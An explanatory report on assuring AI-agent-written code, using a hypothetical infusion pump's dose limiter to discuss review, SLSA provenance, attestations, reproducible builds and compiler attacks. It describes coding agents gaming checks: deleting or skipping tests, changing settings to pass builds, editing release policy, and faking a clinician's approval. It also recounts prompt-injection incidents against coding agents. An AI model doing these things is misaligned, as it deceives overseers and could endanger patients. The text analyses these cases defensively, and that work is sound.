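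It is unknown whether people find more faults this way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves for future research which evidence improves the review of AI-written changes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with models as the reviewers. Each experiment used five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule, but when a bug required knowledge of the field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. On one function, all five runs missed the wrong calculation method, raised a different point about sorting, and declared the code correct. A written specification could supply the missing knowledge, but the experiments had no human reviewers and far too few functions to give a general detection rate.

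Reviewers also need to know where the evidence came from, since expected results copied from the limiter's own output can't show that the limiter is correct. The company should therefore have people review the specification and critical cases first, and keep reading the code wherever an undetected fault could change a dose.

### Models that assist reviewers

A model can also read the change first and give the reviewer a list of possible problems. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, some developers started from a review written by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and tended to look only at the parts of the code it mentioned. They reported more minor issues than developers without the AI review, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Another group received a review that identified every planted issue, but they also saved no time because they still had to understand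 and check each comment.

GPT-4 is now very old, and current models find many more faults. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which suggests that such tools are useful. But they may still affect human reviewers' attention. A respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already mentioned any other problem. A better model could make that assumption more tempting.

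Merge data can't show whether review catches bad changes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that bot-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given time than pull requests without a Copilot review. Copilot may have exposed bad changes, or the bots' changes may have been worse to begin with.

A simple precaution is for reviewers to examine the software before they see the AI's comments. In experiments on other kinds of AI advice, people relied on the AI less uncritically when they had to work on the problem before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. A pump engineer, for example, could write down three ways the limiter might fail and test them before reading the model's comments.

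*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should replace human inspection. If people catch only about 40% of faults, a model may well catch more, and a company that keeps slow human review out of habit could be releasing worse software. The paper's proposed safeguard is agreement among several reviewing agents, but this works only to the extent that their errors are independent, and the paper acknowledges that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to create. A strong model is probably best used to search all 10,000 lines for faults, while people decide what the pump must do and verify the parts that affect the dose.

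### Keeping people able to review

That division of work assumes the company still has people who understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging code, with no significant gain in speed on average. If advanced programmers are the best reviewers, as Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest, a company whose junior engineers only supervise agents may run short of good reviewers later.

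Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a remedy. An independent auditor selects a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they cannot, they stop developing it, and any release that depends on it waits until they can. The proposal is for AI laboratories, and there is no evidence yet that such audits reduce faults.

A pump company could try this on a small scale before release 4.2. The auditor might ask the engineer who approved the limiter what happens to the step count if the power fails during a syringe change. A good answer would not prove that the limiter is correct, so somebody should still cut the power during a change and check the count. If the engineer cannot answer, the company should treat the limiter as unverified, even if the record shows it was approved.

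## Does the evidence belong to the software being released?

When an engineer cuts the power to test the limiter, the result applies only to the program that was running. The file sent to the hospital may contain a different program, and in that case even an excellent test supports no claim about the hospital's pump. The assurance case for release 4.2 therefore has a separate sub-claim that the evidence belongs to this release.

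Most mismatches have ordinary causes. For example, two changes that are harmless alone can together make the limiter lose its count at a restart. If two agents make them on separate copies of the program, each copy can pass all 40 tests. Merging the changes creates a third program that nobody has tested, so neither test log, though genuine, covers the program the company now has.

| What differs | Example |
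|---|---|
| A file | An agent tidies the limiter's code after the last test run |
| The build environment | The test service and the release service use different versions of the compiler |
| The test configuration | An agent marks the power-cut test "skip" because the simulator is slow, and the log reports no failures |
| The run | Today's tests time out, so the release script picks up yesterday's log |

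Attackers exploit the same gaps. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users, lists several cases, including SolarWinds, where attackers broke into the build platform and made it insert malicious behaviour during each build. A review of the source code would have found nothing wrong.

### Hashes, signatures and in-toto

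A cryptographic hash can distinguish two programs that share a name such as "release 4.2". A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. A test service can therefore report that 40 tests passed on the program whose hash begins 9b02.

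Anyone could write that report without running a test, so the service signs it with a secret key. The signed report is called an attestation. People with the matching public key can check which key signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

In-toto is an open framework for such records. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019), it specifies the steps in a supply chain, who may carry out each one, and how the files passed between steps connect. An in-toto attestation identifies a file by its hash (the subject) and contains claims about it (the predicate). The in-toto project publishes ready-made predicates for common uses. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) tried the framework on 30 past supply-chain compromises, which had affected hundreds of millions of users.

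### Attestations for release 4.2

Suppose the pump company sets up three services, each with its own key. The hashes below are shortened and invented.

1. Two engineers approve the limiter change, which becomes commit c41f. The source-control system signs a statement that the commit entered the release branch under the branch's rules.
2. The build service fetches c41f into a clean environment and compiles it into program 9b02. It signs a provenance record, which describes how it produced the program. SLSA's format for this record includes the program's hash, the identity of the build service, the parameters that a user could set, and the dependencies that the build fetched, such as compiler e530.
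3. The test service loads 9b02 into a test pump, runs the tests and signs the results. The in-toto format for test results has fields for the configuration, the overall result, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. Here the configuration, 77ae, lists the 40 tests and the simulator settings.
4. A small conventional program compares these records with the company's release policy.
5. At the factory, the loading tool calculates the hash of the file it is about to install and refuses anything except 9b02.

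| Policy question | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Who approved the source? | Two people on the company's list, for commit c41f |
| Who built the program? | The release service, signing with its own key |
| What went into it? | Commit c41f and compiler e530, with no unexpected parameters |
| What did the tests cover? | Program 9b02 under configuration 77ae, with 40 passes |

One defeater in the pump's assurance case was that an agent changed a compiler setting after the last test run to make a failing build pass. That change produces a new program, say 5d18. The policy program finds no test results for 5d18 in these records and blocks the release, even if nobody noticed the change.

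The policy still depends on the build service. Under SLSA, the parameters a user can set are untrusted and must be checked, but the builder is trusted, including its hardware and the people who run it. SLSA requires only a "best effort" list of dependencies, even at the highest build level. If the company wants to be sure that compiler e530 appears in the record, it has to arrange that itself.

SLSA (2025) published a complete example using a joke program that detects software built on a Friday. The example's test record refers to the source commit, and the policy uses the provenance record to link that commit to the finished program. A pump company should test the finished program directly, because the compiler can affect how the limiter behaves.

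The example also keeps its policy outside the build so that a build step cannot alter it. But the policy is in the project's own source repository, and the workflow does not pin its version, so an agent with permission to merge changes there could relax the policy before the build starts. The article also prints two different hashes for what should be the same file, probably because they were copied from different runs. A reader can easily miss the mismatch, so a program should compare the hashes.

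### What the SLSA levels guarantee

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Against honest mistakes, such as building the wrong commit |
| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| L3 | Separate builds cannot influence each other, and build steps cannot reach the signing key | Against tampering during the build |

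The step from L2 to L3 is especially important when agents write build scripts. If a script can read the signing key, an agent, or anyone who has manipulated the agent, can sign a false record. The Friday program reached only L2 because the example created the provenance record in the same job as the build.

SLSA (2025) added a separate track for source code in version 1.2, and tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, summarises the four source levels. L1 requires version control, L2 adds tamper-resistant records of each change, L3 adds continuously enforced rules on important branches, and L4 adds review by two trusted persons. But SLSA does not require an account to correspond to a legal identity. If the pump company wants two human reviewers, it needs to keep its own list of human accounts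 and prevent agents from using those accounts.

All these levels concern origin and integrity, and SLSA explicitly excludes code quality. A limiter that wrongly counts by the clock hour could therefore reach the top level of both tracks. Two engineers could share the agent's misreading and approve the commit, an uncompromised service could build it, and tests based on the same misreading could pass on the exact program being released. SLSA also rates each program separately from its dependencies, so an L3 pump program may contain a library with no provenance.

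### Reproducible builds

A company can reduce its dependence on one build service by making the build reproducible, which means the same inputs always produce a bit-for-bit identical program. It can then build release 4.2 on two independent platforms and compare the hashes. An implant like the one at SolarWinds would make the hashes differ, unless it had infected both platforms in the same way.

SLSA calls this a "verified reproducible" build and accepts it as one way to meet the build requirements, but does not demand it. Two platforms that run the same pipeline software may share a vulnerability, and neither will detect a malicious change in the source. Some programs are hard to build identically, for instance because the build writes the current time into the file. A manufacturer that keeps its source code secret would have to let outsiders see it or pay for a second platform of its own.

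### The compromised compiler

Both platforms could also use the same bad compiler. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described this danger. An attacker could make a compiler recognise the limiter and leave out the line that refuses excessive doses. An engineer who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so the attacker adds a second one, which inserts both tricks into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiles its own source code. Once the bad compiler is built, the attacker deletes both tricks from the source. The source is then clean, but every compiler built from it with the bad one is also bad. Two build platforms using these compilers would produce identical pump programs, so comparing the programs would not reveal the missing line.

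David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T a different compiler for the same language. Write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with A itself. The check has two stages:

A₁ = T(s)  and  A₂ = A₁(s)

If A is clean, A₂ should be identical to it. A₁ will differ from A because T translates code in its own way, but both implement s, so they should produce the same output when they compile s. If A contains Thompson's tricks and T does not insert them, A₁ and A₂ will both be clean, and comparing A₂ with A will reveal the tampering.

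This argument assumes that T compiles s correctly and does not contain the same attack, that the compilation is deterministic, and that the engineer has the complete source and the original settings. T can be slow or have other faults, as long as they do not affect this compilation. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a different setting, but a match shows that A corresponds to its source code. Somebody must still read that source, because an attack openly present in s passes the check.

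### Recording what an agent did

A provenance record that starts at the commit does not show how an agent arrived at the code. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes an inventory of each agent run that would list the model and its provider, the version of the software that runs the agent, its tools and loaded instructions, the documents it retrieved, the isolated environment it worked in, and the files it influenced. Each entry would be marked as declared, inferred or verified. The pump company should also keep the prompt and the agent's permissions.

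This inventory is mainly useful for tracing mistakes. If an engineer discovers that a data sheet giving 0.01 ml per motor step is out of date, the company can look up every change made by an agent that read the data sheet, including changes to the alarm software that nobody would have connected with the motor.

Engineers cannot use the inventory to check a change by running the agent again. Even with the same prompt, the model may generate different text, its provider may have retired it, and a web page or test result that the agent used may have changed. A second run can produce different code even if the record of the first is accurate, and identical code may still be incorrect. The company therefore has to preserve and verify the commit itself.

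SLSA defines source as material that people have directly "authored or reviewed", and it does not trace provenance any further back. An agent's commit therefore meets the definition only if a person has reviewed it, but a build service will compile the commit either way.

### Agents that can change the checks

An accurate signed record is little help if the agent controls what the test service runs. If the agent deletes the power-cut test, 39 tests remain, and the service signs an accurate record of 39 passes. A policy that requires only "no failures" would accept that record. The pump company's policy would reject it because the policy requires configuration 77ae, which includes all 40 tests. But the agent could remove that requirement if it could also edit the policy.

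SLSA recommends keeping compiler settings next to the source code, so that a check of the source also covers the settings. This works well against an outsider who tampers with the build. But a coding agent that is allowed to edit the source can also edit the settings, so the company should require a named engineer to approve any change to them. The policy, the list of required tests and the signing keys should be kept where the agent has no write access.

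It is safer to enforce these limits outside the agent's own software. A rule that stops an agent from changing the test list in its file editor may not stop it from doing so with a shell command, but if the source server refuses the agent's account, neither route works. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had several routes to similar powers. Of those 152, 93% had some form of approval control and 70% had some form of isolation, but the study counted visible mechanisms and did not establish whether they worked.

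### Compromised agents in build systems

Several attacks since 2025 have involved both coding agents and build systems. In July 2025, an outsider added code to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, using an access token with excessive permissions that was exposed through a build configuration. The code instructed the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but an error in the code kept it from running. The company revoked the credentials and released a clean version.

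A month later, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated workflow of Nx, a widely used build tool, to steal a publishing token. They published malicious versions that prompted coding agents on developers' computers to search for secrets, and many developers had to replace exposed passwords and keys. The Nx team stopped relying on long-lived tokens for publishing.

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, that installed another agent on users' computers. Cline had used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public, and an attacker could write a report that manipulated this agent and gave them a way to reach the project's publishing credentials. The project had already removed the sorting agent after a researcher's warning, but a stolen credential still worked. After the unauthorised release, the project revoked the credential and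 withdrew that version.

Provenance checks would have helped with Nx and Cline. Their malicious versions did not come from the normal release process, so a user who required a valid build record could have rejected them. In the Amazon case, the official process built the altered source, so the provenance could have been entirely accurate, and only stricter control over the source would have stopped the release. The Cline case also suggests that the pump company should not run an agent that reads messages from strangers where it could gain access to release credentials.

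### Renewing evidence after a change

Once records identify exactly what they cover, a company can work out what a change invalidates.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the limiter | Review, proof, build record and tests | The measured volume of a motor step |
| The limit drops from 10 ml to 8 ml | Specification, expected results, proof and the clinician's approval | The motor measurement and the existing build record |
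| A new compiler | Build record, timing analysis and tests of the compiled program | Review and proof of the source code |
| A new motor | Step volume and the beaker test | The proof that the program allows at most 1,000 steps |
| A new coding model | Measured failure rates for the agent | Tests and proofs of programs that already exist |

A program's hash stays the same when its requirement changes. If the limit drops to 8 ml, program 9b02 still has a valid signature and 40 passing tests, but those tests now check the wrong limit. The evidence therefore has to identify both the program and the version of the requirement it was tested against.

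A model update, by contrast, can invalidate a coding agent's tool qualification without changing the limiter's code. Koch suggests that an update may also invalidate reviews by the old model. This seems too strict for unchanged code, because the update doesn't affect the quality of a review already done. But the company can no longer use the old model's measured miss rate to judge how many faults the new model will catch.

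### Continuous assurance

Koch's proposal would automate these decisions for every requested merge, release or installation. Each piece of evidence refers to an exact artefact and a frozen set of requirements, acceptance criteria and policies. An agent that fails a test can propose a change to the criteria, but the change applies only to a later cycle.

The most useful idea is a limit on what each source of evidence can establish. Let properties(e) be what a piece of evidence e claims to show, and Cap(source(e)) what the company has decided that its source is able to show. The trusted part is the overlap:

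TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

A claim is sufficiently supported only when the trusted parts of its passing evidence together cover everything the claim requires, and no relevant evidence shows a failure or error. Suppose the claim about power cuts requires a passing test on a real pump and a clinician's approval of the expected result. The test service can establish only the first. If an agent writes "clinician approved" into the test report, the strict version of Koch's system rejects the report, and the claim remains unresolved until the clinician signs.

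Koch grades independence in a similar way. A second session of a model with fresh context ranks just above the agent checking itself, and a different model or prompt does not by itself give the reviewer separate authority. An unmet criterion can be waived only through a recorded exception with a limited scope, and the result is then marked "waived", not "pass". The system checks the hash, the policy and the approvals again immediately before the release takes effect, in case something changed after the decision.

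These rules would catch several of the mismatches described above, but because one failure blocks a claim, a single false oracle or faulty test harness can hold up a correct program, as Sion and April's experiment showed. The rules also don't protect against a wrong requirement that people accept into the frozen set, a case Koch places outside the system's scope.

Reusing old evidence is the hardest part. Koch allows it only when the company knows everything the evidence depends on and none of it has changed. If the list of dependencies may be incomplete, the company must repeat more of the work. Suppose agents merge 50 changes a day, five of them have uncertain effects, and each of those five triggers a 12-hour test on a real pump. The company then needs 60 hours of testing a day, which requires three test pumps. It should not reduce that testing by accepting an agent's unverified claim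 that a change cannot affect the limiter.

A company with monthly releases could run the full pump tests only on release candidates and use quicker checks for daily merges. If a candidate fails, any of about 1,000 changes could be responsible. Engineers can usually find a single faulty change in about ten runs by testing the version halfway through the month and then repeatedly halving the remaining range.

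Nobody yet knows how well Koch's full proposal works in practice. The reference software behaves as intended in its own test scenarios, but Koch reports no trials in production and no reduction in faults. The proposed next steps include a benchmark against simpler rules, such as accepting any signed evidence, and a field study comparing the system with ordinary testing and review. The pump company could run a small version of the benchmark before release 4.2. It could submit last month's test log, an approval for a different commit and a record with one test missing, and see whether its release policy rejects all three.
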